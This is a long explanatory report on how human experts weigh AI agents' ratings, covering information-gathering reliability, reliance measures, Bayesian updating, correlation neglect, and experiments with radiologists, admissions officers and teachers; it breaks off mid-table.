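# When human experts trust an AI agent's assessment, and how their view of its information gathering affects that trust

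## What does it mean for an expert to trust an AI agent's assessment?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes several steps by itself, such as searching the web, interviewing someone or running database queries, before it reports. Organisations can use such agents to assess cases such as job applicants, security alerts, start-ups or families at risk. The agent collects evidence and sums it up in a rating, where "low" is unfavourable to the person or thing assessed and "high" is favourable. A human expert then weighs the rating against their own analysis before making a decision. Research on trust in machines began with automated systems in industry, most of which received their data ready-made. When an agent finds its own evidence, the expert also has to consider whether it looked in the right places.

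Suppose an analyst at an investment fund is considering a company that sells scheduling software to hospitals. She has met the founders and spoken to two customers, and she would give the company 7 out of 10. The fund's agent has gone through filings, news and product reviews, and it rates the company 3. The agent may have found a lawsuit she had not heard of, or it may have confused the company with another of the same name, and she cannot tell which from the score alone.

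### Three steps behind a rating

To produce that 3, the agent gathered evidence, interpreted it and issued a rating. Each step can fail while the other two succeed.

*Investor's Last Exam* (Jiang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents on professional company research, describes a company that has to refinance its debt. Its cash, cash flow and unused credit line seem to be enough, but the loan agreement contains a covenant (a condition the borrower must keep) that can stop the company from drawing the credit. An agent that never opens the loan agreement can do its sums correctly, reason soundly from what it has gathered and still give a high rating that is wrong.

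In the same test, some agents failed to interpret figures correctly. The agents were asked whether stronger cash flow had reduced the outside funding that AEP, an American power company, needed. Cash from operations had risen by $750 million from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, but net spending on investment had risen by $1,255 million, so the funding gap had widened by $505 million. All eleven agents retrieved the eight figures they needed, but only five reached the conclusion the figures support.

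The evidence on the rating step is a little less clear. *Herculean* (Peng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) had agents write weekly reports on four large American companies and commit to a rating between Strong Buy and Strong Sell. The system with the best reports, which averaged 8.82 out of 10, issued ratings that lost money on average. But thirteen weeks of share prices are a noisy measure of a rating's quality, since even a sensible rating can lose money. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives clearer evidence, using tests built from the work of seven companies that use agents in their core business. It found that an agent screening job applicants might put technical depth first for one candidate and breadth of experience first for another in the same batch. Nobody can compare scores produced that way, even if the agent has read every résumé correctly.

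Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SearchAuditor*, examined 1,243 failed runs by search agents and attributed only 22.8% to a failure to retrieve decisive evidence. In a quarter of all the failures, the retrieved text contained the correct answer word for word. Missing evidence accounted for 29% to 33% of failures among the agents that searched least and 16% to 19% among those that searched most. *TaxoBench* (2026) suggests that gathering is a bigger problem. Its agents had to assemble the research literature on a topic, and the best found about 21% of the papers that experts had cited; newer agents in a re-test found about 25% at most.

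The difference is probably due to the task. Liang and colleagues mostly used questions with short, definite answers, which a single page may contain. Assessing a start-up or a family seems more like assembling a literature, because the evidence is scattered and nobody knows how much of it exists. The analyst should therefore take little reassurance from the 22.8%.

### What reliable gathering consists of

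Information-gathering reliability is how completely and accurately an agent collects the evidence relevant to a case, not how well it reasons from that evidence. Its four parts are coverage, accuracy of what the agent reports, source quality, and timeliness.

Coverage is the share of the relevant evidence that the agent finds. In one task, Lu and colleagues asked for an account of failures among AI start-ups, and no model mentioned the distressed sale of Robin AI, a prominent case. The models had searched for AI start-ups in general, got back mostly funding announcements, and never searched for bankruptcies. An agent that misses bad news will tend to give ratings that are too high. Such gaps are also easy to overlook. *LifeSearch* (2026), a test of research agents on everyday and work questions, notes that a fluent summary can address the broad topic and still omit names, figures and dates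 that the task required.

Accuracy fails when the agent finds the right document but misreports it. In another of Lu and colleagues' tasks, a model identified the correct research paper but credited it to the wrong university and reported the paper's result on one mathematics exam (43.3%) instead of its average (62.1%). Some errors arise later. Many research agents consist of several programs that pass notes to one another, and *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) points out that both facts and citations can degrade as the notes are passed along and shortened.

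Source quality is a separate matter, because a poor source may happen to be right. Liang and colleagues count it as a failure when an agent treats a search snippet or headline as proof, or relies on a secondary source when the question calls for the original. In the hospital-software case, the agent might take the company's revenue from a trade blog even though audited accounts were available.

An assessment is not timely if its evidence comes from the wrong period. When asked about the latest funding round of Harvey, a legal-AI company, Claude Opus 4.6 gave figures for an earlier round, roughly $300 million at a $3 billion valuation, without indicating that they might be out of date. The correct figures were $160 million at an $8 billion valuation. That model dates from early 2026 and newer ones may do better, but *LifeSearch* found in October that agents were still using current data to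 answer questions about an earlier date.

Professional standards address many of the same points. *FinAutoRubric* (2026), which produces criteria for grading financial agents, requires a credit analysis to concern the right borrower, identify sources for the figures its argument depends on, date its market data and state which inputs were estimates or unavailable. An expert can check most of this by comparing the report with its sources. It is harder to check whether the agent missed a relevant document, because the expert will notice the omission only if she already has some reason to expect that document.

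### Trust and reliance

In this report, trust is the expert's belief that the agent's assessment is reliable. Reliance is how far the expert's decision follows that assessment. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a study of explainable AI, treats trustworthiness as a property of the system and trust as a state of the user.

Experts' trust in an agent often doesn't match their reliance on it. The analyst may trust the agent but keep her own view because she is more confident in it, or distrust the agent but follow it because she has thirty companies to screen by Friday. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) cites an earlier experiment in which people who considered themselves very familiar with a task trusted an intelligent assistant more but relied on it less. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' answers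 to a trust questionnaire correlated at 0.425 with their tendency to follow the AI's recommendation. That accounts for about 18% of the variation in following, so a survey of experts' trust in an agent is a rough guide to how they will use its ratings.

Beliefs about the system matter. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), people judged from photographs whether someone was over 21. Participants gave the AI's advice about 0.03 more weight, on a scale from 0 to 1, for every ten points of accuracy they attributed to it, and about 0.03 less for every ten points of confidence in their own first estimate. These are correlations, and participants' beliefs about the AI were about its overall accuracy. The questionnaire study and the experiment that He and colleagues cite concerned trust in a system as a whole. None of the three studies separated out beliefs about how well the AI had gathered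 its information.

### Measuring reliance

The commonest design asks people for an answer, shows them advice and then asks again. Where the answer is a number, researchers compute the weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If the analyst starts at 7, sees the agent's 3 and settles on 6, her weight on advice is (6 − 7) ÷ (3 − 7) = 0.25. A value of 0 means she did not move, 0.5 means she took the average, and 1 means she adopted the agent's rating. The measure is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, so researchers drop those cases. If she instead moved away from the agent's rating, from 7 to 8, her weight on advice would be −0.25. *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* (Bogert, Schecter and Watson, 2021) writes the formula with absolute values, which would give her 0.25, the same score as for moving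 to 6.

When the answer is a choice, such as invest or decline, researchers count how often the expert switches to the agent's choice. Suppose the analyst and the agent assess 40 companies, and her first choice differs from the agent's on 12 of them. She then switches to the agent's choice on 3 of the 12. The switch fraction, as defined by He and colleagues, is the number of switches divided by the number of initial disagreements, which is 3 ÷ 12, or 25%. If she doesn't change her choice on the 28 companies where they already agreed, her final choices match the agent's on 31 of 40, or about 78%. That figure overstates her reliance on the agent, because 28 of the 31 matches existed before she saw any rating. Raees and Papangelis (2026) make this objection to agreement rates generally in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments.

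A third method varies the rating at random. Suppose the fund shows its analysts ratings for 200 companies, and a coin toss decides whether each rating appears one point above or below the one the agent gave. The analysts pursue 40 of the 100 companies with raised ratings and 28 of the 100 with lowered ones. Because the coin toss makes the two groups alike on average in everything else, the estimated effect of two rating points is 12 percentage points. This method needs no first estimate, and it detects influence that the analysts would not notice or admit. But it requires showing experts slightly false ratings, and it yields an average that reveals little about any one analyst.

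### When trust is right, too high or too low

None of these measures shows whether the expert was right to change their judgment. To assess that, researchers compare the expert's trust with the agent's reliability and capabilities. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) uses terms from the automation researchers Lee and See. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's reliability, undertrust is trust that falls short of its capabilities, and calibrated trust matches both.

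An expert's trust has to match the agent's reliability case by case. For example, an agent's ratings might be right for 95% of listed companies, which must publish accounts, and for 50% of private ones, about which it can find little. If two-thirds of the fund's cases are listed companies, the agent is right 80% of the time overall. An analyst who gives every rating an 80% chance of being right is correct on average, but she trusts the agent too little on listed companies and far too much on private ones because she doesn't know where it finds little information.

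Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that calibration presupposes a known right answer, which many real decisions lack. If the fund declines the hospital-software company, it may never learn whether 3 or 7 was the more accurate rating. This is a serious objection to any claim to measure calibration on the final rating. It seems weaker for the gathering step, since people can check whether an agent found an existing lawsuit even if they cannot establish what the company was worth. They would still need a fairly complete list of what there was to find.

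One departure from calibrated trust is algorithm aversion, which means giving an algorithm's advice less weight than its accuracy warrants, or less than the same advice from a person. In the classic cases, people had just seen the algorithm make a mistake. A weight of 0.25 therefore doesn't show aversion without one of these comparisons. People can also give advice more weight when they think it comes from an algorithm. In their first experiment, Bogert and colleagues asked participants to estimate the number of people in photographs and gave them all the same correct advice. Participants gave it about 0.11 more weight when it was attributed to an algorithm than when it was attributed to the average guess of 5,000 people. Only the label differed, so the result doesn't show how people judge an agent's search.

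Automation bias is accepting an automated output despite available evidence that it is wrong. The analyst shows it if she lowers the company's rating because the agent reports no paying customers, even though she has two signed customer contracts on her desk. If she follows a high rating because neither she nor the agent knew of the loan covenant, she may have trusted the agent too much, but this isn't automation bias because she had nothing in front of her that contradicted the rating.

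### Why experts are a special case

Unlike most participants in online experiments, an expert brings private information to the decision, meaning knowledge about the case that the agent lacks. The analyst, for example, has heard the founders answer awkward questions. That is a legitimate reason to give the agent's rating less weight, though how much less depends partly on information overlap, the extent to which she and the agent draw on the same evidence. A low weight from an expert is harder to interpret than one from a lay person because it may reflect either aversion to the agent or private information.

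The analyst's first opinion, a 7, may also rest on weeks of work, and she may already have defended it to colleagues, whereas Bogert and colleagues' participants guessed the size of a crowd just before they saw the advice. Her professional reputation is at stake too, which could make her more or less likely to follow the agent. It would be awkward to explain why she overrode the agent if she turned out to be wrong, but the fund has little reason to employ an analyst who always follows it.

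In earlier work cited by He and colleagues, experts discounted algorithmic advice more than lay people did. Private information, commitment to a first opinion, concern for reputation and overconfidence could each explain this. Experiments offer limited help in telling these explanations apart, because 20 of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed tested lay people or crowd workers. About half of the papers acknowledged this limitation.

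## How much should a low or a high rating change an expert's mind?

How far a rating should move an expert depends on how much more often the agent gives that rating to bad cases than to good ones. Bayes' rule, which describes how a rational person revises a belief when evidence arrives, turns this into arithmetic. The rule is simplest in odds, where a 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4:

odds after the rating = odds before the rating × likelihood ratio

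The likelihood ratio is the probability that the agent would give this rating to a bad case, divided by the probability that it would give the same rating to a good one. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

### Missed evidence and invented evidence

Suppose an analyst at an investment fund knows that 20% of the companies she sees have a serious flaw. A low rating from the fund's agent means that it reports such a flaw, and a high rating means that it looked and found none. Suppose also that the agent is thorough, finding 90% of flaws and raising a false alarm on 5% of sound companies. The likelihood ratio of a low rating is 0.90 ÷ 0.05 = 18, which raises the odds of a flaw from 1:4 to 18:4, a chance of about 82%. The likelihood ratio of a high rating is 0.10 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.105, which lowers the chance of a flaw to 2.6%.

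A second agent rarely flags a sound company, but its coverage is poor, so it finds only 40% of flaws. A third agent finds as many flaws as the thorough one but raises false alarms on 30% of sound companies, perhaps because it confuses companies with similar names.

| Agent | Flaws found | False alarms | Chance of a flaw after a low rating | Chance of a flaw after a high rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
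| Thorough | 90% | 5% | 82% | 2.6% |
| Poor coverage | 40% | 5% | 67% | 14% |
| Invents evidence | 90% | 30% | 43% | 3.4% |

Of 1,000 companies, 200 have a flaw. The agent with poor coverage gives 880 high ratings, 120 of them to flawed companies. The thorough agent gives 780 high ratings, 20 of them to flawed companies. Most of the low ratings from the agent that invents evidence are wrong (240 of 420), but only 20 of its 580 high ratings are.

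Missed evidence therefore mainly weakens high ratings, and invented evidence mainly weakens low ones. On a logarithmic scale, where pieces of evidence add up, poor coverage removes about 80% of the force of a high rating and 28% of the force of a low one. Invention removes 62% of the force of a low rating and 14% of the force of a high one. An analyst needs to know whether an agent tends to miss evidence or invent it, because discounting all its ratings by half on a vague sense that it is unreliable would be wrong for both of these agents.

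Whether the difference matters depends on what the analyst has to decide. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), a study of radiologists, models an expert who acts once her odds of a problem exceed the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a missed case. If wrongly declining a sound company costs the fund as much as investing in a flawed one, the analyst should decline when the chance of a flaw is above 50%. A low rating from either of the first two agents raises the chance above 50%, but a low rating from the agent that invents evidence leaves it at 43%, so she should still invest. If investing in a flawed company is nine times as costly as declining a sound one, the threshold drops to 10%. She would then decline without any rating, and a high rating from the agent with poor coverage shouldn't change her mind, since it leaves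 a 14% chance of a flaw. A high rating from either of the other agents should lead her to invest.

She will seldom know the agent's error rates. If she thinks it equally likely to be the thorough agent or the one that invents evidence, she should average their rates, which gives 90% of flaws found and 17.5% false alarms. A low rating then means a 56% chance of a flaw. This is below the midpoint of the two agents' separate figures, 82% and 43%, because the agent that invents evidence gives more low ratings, so a low rating is weak evidence that she is dealing with that agent. She would learn more by comparing the agent's ratings with her own findings over many cases.

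### When the expert and the agent share evidence

Once the analyst has evidence of her own, the likelihood ratio has to measure what the rating adds to it. Suppose she starts at even odds on another company, and its files persuade her that a flaw is four times as likely as not. The agent then gives a low rating that, on its own, has a likelihood ratio of 4. If the agent used different evidence, she should multiply her odds by 4 to get 16 to 1, or 94%. If it read the same files and reached the same conclusion, she should stay at 4 to 1, or 80%, because she has already counted those files. The agent's agreement would give her some protection against having misread a page, but it would add no new evidence about the company.

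An expert who goes to 16 to 1 in both situations counts the shared files twice, an error called correlation neglect. The error can be large when the prior chance is small. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, describe a disease that affects one patient in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and falsely flag 1% of healthy patients. If only one of them has examined the patient and flags the disease, the probability that the patient has it is 6.5%. Two flags based on independent evidence raise it to 83.1%. But if the AI only reprocessed what the doctor had seen, so that their flags always came together, the probability after two flags would still be 6.5%.

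In Infobae's *El MIT creó un modelo que predice cuándo la IA mejora* (2026), Amine Bennouna, who co-wrote the paper, compares the effect to an echo chamber, because an AI that repeats what a person already thinks strengthens the belief without adding evidence. The person may have caused the repetition. If the analyst pastes her own memo into the agent's instructions, the agent's report will partly repeat it. Sky News Arabia sensibly advises people making important decisions to keep what they told an assistant separate from what it added.

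Agarwal and colleagues found signs of correlation neglect among professionals. They had 227 radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. The AI's output was the probability of an abnormality, so a high number was the unfavourable result. To study how the radiologists revised their beliefs, the researchers used the cases that the same radiologist had read both with and without the AI, and fitted this equation:

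log-odds with the AI = d × log-odds from own reading + b × log of the AI's likelihood ratio

For a rational radiologist, b and d are both 1, and the likelihood ratio measures only what the AI adds to her own reading. The estimates were 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence far too little weight relative to their own. The best-fitting version of the equation also assumed that they treated the AI's prediction as independent of their reading, although both came from the same image.

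This second mistake can push a belief in the wrong direction. Suppose an abnormality occurs in 10% of patients, a radiologist looks at the X-ray and thinks it 50% likely, and the AI gives 30%. The AI's estimate is a reason for the radiologist to be less sure, because the radiologist has already taken the X-ray into account. But it looks like evidence that the abnormality is present if the radiologist compares it with the 10% base rate. In the experiment, when the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average raised their estimates, whereas a rational reader would have lowered them.

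Agarwal and colleagues prove that an expert who gives her own evidence full weight, and whose only mistake is to give the AI too little, never decides worse with the AI than without it, because her belief moves in the right direction, just not far enough. An expert who neglects the fact that she and the AI share some evidence may decide worse with it. The study used predictions from an image classifier that was given its X-rays, so it doesn't show what experts believe about an agent's search. The researchers did tell the radiologists that the algorithm used only the X-ray, but this apparently wasn't enough to make them allow for the overlap with their own evidence.

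### When an agent helps, harms or should decide alone

Amin and colleagues built their model to find out when this neglect does more harm than an AI's advice does good. An expert estimates a quantity, such as what a company is worth, and loses more the further her estimate is from the truth. She and the AI each see some of a large pool of small clues and average what they see. Precision, 1 divided by the variance of the error, measures how good each average is and grows in proportion to the number of clues. The overlap coefficient, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the expert already has.

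A rational expert uses only the part of the AI's estimate that she could not have predicted from her own. If she and the AI each have a precision of 1, and she already has half of its clues, that new part has a precision of only 1/3. The clues she lacks have a precision of 1/2, but she cannot recover all of it because the AI's single number combines them with clues she has already used. A list of the evidence would let her separate them, so an agent's sources can be more useful to an expert than its score.

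The same quantities determine how much weight the analyst should give the agent's advice. If she knew little beforehand and the evidence is independent, the right weight is the agent's precision divided by the sum of the agent's precision and her own. When she moved from 7 to 6, she gave the agent a weight of 0.25, which is right if its evidence is a third as precise as hers. If she already had half of that agent's evidence, the right weight would fall to about 0.17. When the two are equally precise, the right weight is 0.5 at any overlap short of complete, and the overlap affects only how confident she should be afterwards.

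Amin and colleagues then give the expert one flaw. She knows how precise the AI is, but she treats its estimate as independent of hers. Write p, h and a for the precision of her prior knowledge, her own evidence and the AI's estimate, and T for their sum. Her average squared error is

1/T + 2λa/T²

The first term is the error she would make if the evidence really were independent, and the second is the error that overlap adds. Comparing their sum with her error when she decides alone, 1/(p + h), and the AI's error when it decides alone, 1/(p + a), shows who should decide. The table sets p and h to 1, so the AI's precision is relative to the expert's.

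| Share of the AI's evidence the expert already has | Expert alone is best | Expert with the AI is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | never | AI's precision below 1.55 | above 1.55 |
| 67% | below 0.68 | 0.68 to 1.10 | above 1.10 |
| 85% | below 1 | never | above 1 |

Even a weak AI helps an expert who has less than half of its evidence, because most of its clues are new to her, but a weak AI does harm when she has more than half. With these values, once overlap passes 75%, the best option is the expert alone or the AI alone, whichever is more precise.

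The last column of the table depends entirely on the expert's mistake. A rational expert with access to the AI would always do at least as well as the AI alone, since she could copy its answer if her own evidence added nothing. Amin and colleagues therefore conclude that if experts were taught to allow for overlap, the AI would have to be more capable before removing them improved accuracy. Their comparison covers only accuracy, and a fund or a hospital may want a person to be responsible for the decision even when the AI alone would be more accurate.

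The harm in the middle of the table is small. With these values, the formula gives an increase in the expert's average squared error of at most about 2% at two-thirds overlap and 12.5% at complete overlap. The AI distorts her confidence more. With two-thirds overlap and an AI as precise as she is, her actual error is about 44% larger than she believes, even though the AI has helped her slightly. That matters if she uses her confidence to decide how much money to invest or whether to keep investigating.

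Amin and colleagues also argue that overlap stays roughly constant as an AI improves, provided that it draws clues at random from a fixed pool of sources. Overlap would change if the AI gained access to a new kind of source. The assumption of random draws suits search agents poorly, because search engines tend to return well-known documents first, and the analyst has probably seen those too. An agent that stops searching early may therefore have both poor coverage and high overlap, the combination the model predicts will do harm. An agent that keeps searching until it reaches obscure court records would find more that is new to the analyst.

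### Separate measures of overlap awareness and trust

In that model the expert ignores overlap completely and otherwise gives the AI's evidence its full weight. In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), from the same group of researchers, model an expert who may notice some of the overlap, and who may give the AI too much or too little weight even though she knows how capable it is. She chooses between two answers, such as flawed or sound, by combining her own log-odds with the AI's. Two parameters, awareness and trust, describe how she combines them. Awareness runs from 0, where she ignores the overlap, to 1, where she perceives it correctly. Trust multiplies the AI's evidence, so 1 gives it full weight, 0.5 gives it half, and anything above 1 gives it too much.

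With full awareness, full trust and equally strong evidence on both sides, the expert should multiply her log-odds and the AI's by 1/(1 + λ), then add them. In the earlier example, where each had evidence of 4 to 1, this gives 16 to 1 with no overlap, about 6.3 to 1 (86%) with half overlap, and 4 to 1 with complete overlap. With no awareness, she multiplies the AI's log-odds by her trust and adds the result to her own.

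Trust in this sense is closer to reliance than to belief. Kong and colleagues chose this definition because their AI reports a calibrated probability. A weaker AI would report less extreme probabilities, so the number already reflects the strength of its evidence, and the expert's opinion of the AI's general ability shouldn't change how she uses it. A rating of only "low" or "high" doesn't include that information. The expert has to estimate the likelihood ratio herself from her beliefs about the agent's omissions and false alarms, so her view of how it gathered its evidence matters.

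In this model, a more capable AI can make the pair less accurate. For example, an expert who is right 76% of the time alone might trust the AI fully and ignore the fact that they already have 90% of its evidence. Kong and colleagues' formula implies that the pair would then be right 75.4% of the time with an AI that is right 59% of the time alone, but 75.1% with an AI that is right 65% of the time alone. The pair beats the unaided expert only when the AI's accuracy alone reaches about 74%.

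The reason is that she counts part of her evidence twice and the rest once. When a weak AI has a few of the same clues as she does, she gives those clues twice the weight of equally good clues that only she has. As the AI acquires more clues, mostly ones she already has, this distortion at first grows faster than the new information. If the AI had exactly the same evidence as she does, she would count all of it twice, which would make her overconfident but leave her choice unchanged.

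Distrust partly protects an expert who is unaware that the AI's information overlaps with her own. She is at risk of harm only if the overlap exceeds 1 minus half her trust, which is 50% at full trust and 75% at half trust. Persuading her to trust a weak, redundant AI fully would make her decisions worse. But when the AI is strong, distrust keeps her from using what it adds. Kong and colleagues prove that when the AI is at least as capable as the expert, raising her trust towards 1 never lowers accuracy.

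They also divide the accuracy that an expert loses, compared with a rational one, into two parts. The loss from correlation neglect is what she would lose even if her trust were exactly right. The loss from undertrust is what she also loses by giving the AI too little weight. In another invented example, an analyst is right 76.0% of the time, the agent is right 80.7% of the time, and she already has half of its evidence. If she combined the two assessments rationally, she would be right 81.4% of the time. If she ignored the overlap but trusted the agent fully, she would be right 81.2% of the time. If she also gave it only a quarter of the right weight, that would fall to 78.9%. Of the 2.6 points lost, about 0.3 come from double counting and 2.3 from undertrust. An agent that looks for what the expert lacks reduces the first loss, and better-calibrated trust reduces the second.

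### What happened when people answered questions with an AI

Kong and colleagues applied the model to ChatBench, an existing dataset of online crowd workers' answers to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each worker gave an answer and a level of confidence, saw a response from either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b, both released in 2024, and then answered again. The analysis covers 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 workers. The AI models answered from what they had learned in training, so the study concerns the accuracy of an AI's answers and how people used them. It didn't vary how well the AI gathered information.

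The workers were right 61.2% of the time alone and 82.4% of the time with an AI. Those with GPT-4o reached 85.1%, but the model alone would have scored 88.4%, which puts it in the range where the AI should decide by itself. Those with the weaker Llama model reached 79.5%, while Llama alone scored 78.7%, a difference that could easily be chance. Workers responded to the two models in much the same way, and about 93% of the difference in how much the models helped them came from the models' accuracy.

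The estimate of trust was 0.285, meaning workers gave the AI a little over a quarter of the rational weight. A second method gave 0.254. These figures probably exaggerate how irrational the workers were. The researchers measured the strength of the AI's evidence by how often the model got each question right over about 50 attempts. In 62% of cases the model was always right or never right, which they treated as odds of 199 to 1. The workers saw only one response, not this record, so a rational person in their position would also have given the AI less weight than someone who knew the record.

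A simulation by Kong and colleagues avoids part of this difficulty by looking at choices. It replaced workers' final answers with those of a statistical rule that used each worker's confidence and the AI's record on the question. When worker and AI disagreed, the rule followed GPT-4o 92% of the time, while the workers had followed it 70% of the time. The rule raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points, to 87.7%. With Llama, it lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. The rule did not use Llama's explanations, which the workers had read and could sometimes see were wrong. An expert who inspects an agent's evidence may likewise have good reasons to trust the agent more or less than its track record suggests.

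The data are much less informative about overlap. Kong and colleagues' preferred method puts it at 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, with about 20% in mathematics, 4% in physics and none in moral reasoning. The other method gives 48% for GPT-4o and 37% for Llama, reversing their order. Estimates of the workers' awareness range from 0.315 to 1, depending on the method, so the study rules out little beyond complete neglect. With trust at 0.285, even complete neglect would do harm only if overlap exceeded about 86%, far above any of these estimates. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people underused a strong AI, but it does not directly test the prediction that a redundant AI makes them perform worse.

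An expert and an agent reading the same company filings would probably share much more evidence than a crowd worker and a language model answering physics questions. Radiology is closer to the first case, because the radiologist and the AI look at the same image. According to Sky News Arabia, the researchers plan to extend their tests to radiologists.

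## Do low and high ratings in fact move experts?

Three experiments published in 2026 had very different results. College admissions officers made nearly the same decisions whether they saw the higher or the lower of two scores for an applicant. Teachers corrected an overly harsh mark less fully when they believed an AI had given it. Professional analysts usually adopted whichever option the researchers had told the analysts' AI agent to favour, often against a view the analysts had already stated. None of these experiments varied how well the experts thought the AI had gathered its information.

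### Forecasters and judges

*Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), an early forecasting study, compared 70 national security experts, who make forecasts for a living, with 301 lay people. The experts gave an algorithm's advice less weight than the lay people did. This made their forecasts less accurate, so they probably gave it too little weight. Participants were told that the advice came from an algorithm but learned little about the information behind it.

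Virginia introduced risk scores to guide judges in sentencing people for serious crimes, with a higher score meaning a higher predicted risk of reoffending. Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied the effects. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports their finding that defendants with higher scores received longer sentences and those with lower scores shorter ones. But judges were lenient towards young defendants even when their scores were high, and they used the scores less over time. The state did not get the gains in public safety that the tool's designers had expected.

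Judges may have been lenient without doubting the scores. A judge may accept that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think that youth is a reason for a shorter sentence. Lee and colleagues also cite a randomised trial of a different risk tool, used before trial, in which giving judges the assessment had little overall effect on their decisions. Both studies examined the effect of introducing or providing a score, and neither varied how judges thought the tool had obtained its information.

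### Admissions officers and a randomly chosen score

To test whether a rating's content matters, researchers must change the rating while keeping the case the same. Lee and colleagues did this with 19,545 real applications to a selective American university in the 2021–22 admissions cycle. Many applicants no longer submitted standardised test results, so the university gave its admissions officers a predictive score to help them decide where to focus. The score ran from 1 to 10, with 10 the highest predicted chance of admission. It came from a statistical model, not from an agent that searched for evidence, and the university never used it to admit or reject anyone automatically.

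Lowering some applicants' scores to see whether officers rejected more of them would be unethical, because it would knowingly harm people applying for real places. Lee and colleagues instead trained two models in the same way, one on a single year of past applications and the other on two years. On early applications from the new cycle, the first model would rank a randomly chosen admitted applicant above a randomly chosen rejected one 80.9% of the time, and the second 82.0%. Yet the two models gave different scores to 73.2% of the applicants in the experiment. Officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random, and didn't know which model had produced it.

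The second model did slightly better in testing, but its older data might have made it less suitable for a new year, so the researchers had no clear reason to prefer either. An ethics board approved the study. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the design still had a real consequence for applicants whose officers saw the lower of their two scores.

Because the draw was random, any difference in admission rates between applicants shown with their higher score and those shown with their lower one is due to either the score's value or chance. The comparison doesn't measure the effect of having a score versus having none, since every applicant had one.

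Among the 14,305 applicants whose two scores differed, officers admitted about 4.4% when they saw the higher score and 4.0% when they saw the lower one. The estimated effect of seeing the higher score was 0.42 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −0.2 to +1.1. The estimate was 0.29 points when the first model had given the higher score (−0.7 to +1.2) and 0.56 when the second had (−0.3 to +1.5). None of these estimates is distinguishable from zero.

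So few of these applicants got in that a one-point effect would have raised their chance of admission by about a quarter. The experiment shows that the score did not dominate decisions, but the score could still have harmed an individual applicant.

If officers relied on the score, a wider gap between the two scores should have produced a bigger difference in admissions. Lee and colleagues report admission rates for each size of gap. Where the first model gave the higher score, they print the effects with the sign reversed, as the rates beside them show. The table below corrects the sign and combines both directions of disagreement.

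| Gap between the two scores | Applicants | Change in admission rate when officers saw the higher score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,375 | −0.5 points | −1.6 to +0.5 |
| 2 | 3,880 | +1.3 points | 0.0 to +2.5 |
| 3 | 2,213 | +2.4 points | +1.0 to +3.8 |
| 4 | 1,156 | +0.4 points | −1.7 to +2.5 |
| 5 | 462 | −4.3 points | −7.2 to −1.4 |
| 6 | 164 | +1.2 points | −2.9 to +5.3 |

The effect doesn't grow steadily with the gap, which supports Lee and colleagues' conclusion. The increase at a gap of 3 is the best hint in the data that the score sometimes mattered. But the decrease at a gap of 5 is hard to explain, because officers had no apparent reason to penalise a higher score. The decrease is based on about a dozen admissions, so it may well be due to chance, and the increase at 3 might be too.

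Another possibility is that the score changed officers' opinions of applicants who had no realistic chance of admission. The models disagreed most about applicants in the middle of the range, few of whom the university admits. Lee and colleagues therefore looked separately at applicants who received a 9 or 10 from at least one model. The admission rates they report imply that the higher score raised admission by about half a point in this group, with a rough interval from −1.4 to +2.4. This estimate is again consistent with no effect, but it is too imprecise to settle the question.

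Admission rates rose steadily with the score that officers saw. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that the scores meaningfully informed the decisions, but it is weak evidence. They had trained the models to predict whom the university would admit, so the same pattern would have appeared even if nobody had looked at the scores.

Lee and colleagues suggest that officers may have given the score little weight, or may have used it but treated nearby scores as much the same. Their experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. Giving the score little weight would have been reasonable, because the models used grades, essays and activities that were also in the officers' files, and had no access to recommendation letters or school counsellors' reports. The result is therefore not evidence of algorithm aversion. The experiment also did not test how officers would respond to an AI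 that had gathered its evidence badly, because both models worked from the same information about each applicant.

### Teachers and marks that were plainly wrong

Unlike the university's admissions decisions, a marking exercise can have a right answer. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) used one to study how experts respond to ratings that are too low or too high. The researchers showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a pupil's exercise with five answers, each labelled correct or incorrect, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. They told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that an algorithmic grading system had. The teachers then gave their own mark.

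The suggested mark was always 5. Some teachers saw it on an exercise with four correct answers, which deserved an 8, so the mark was too harsh. Others saw it on an exercise with one correct answer, which deserved a 2, so the mark was too lenient. The researchers randomly assigned both the kind of error and whether the mark was labelled as coming from an AI or a human. They had devised the marks themselves, so the AI and human conditions differed only in the label. Teachers were not told how either grader had examined the work.

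Goulas and colleagues measured how far each teacher's mark was from the fair one. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be 3 points away.

| Suggested mark | Average distance, human label | Average distance, AI label | Adjusted difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 | 0.10 to 0.50 |
| Too lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 | −0.63 to 0.41 |

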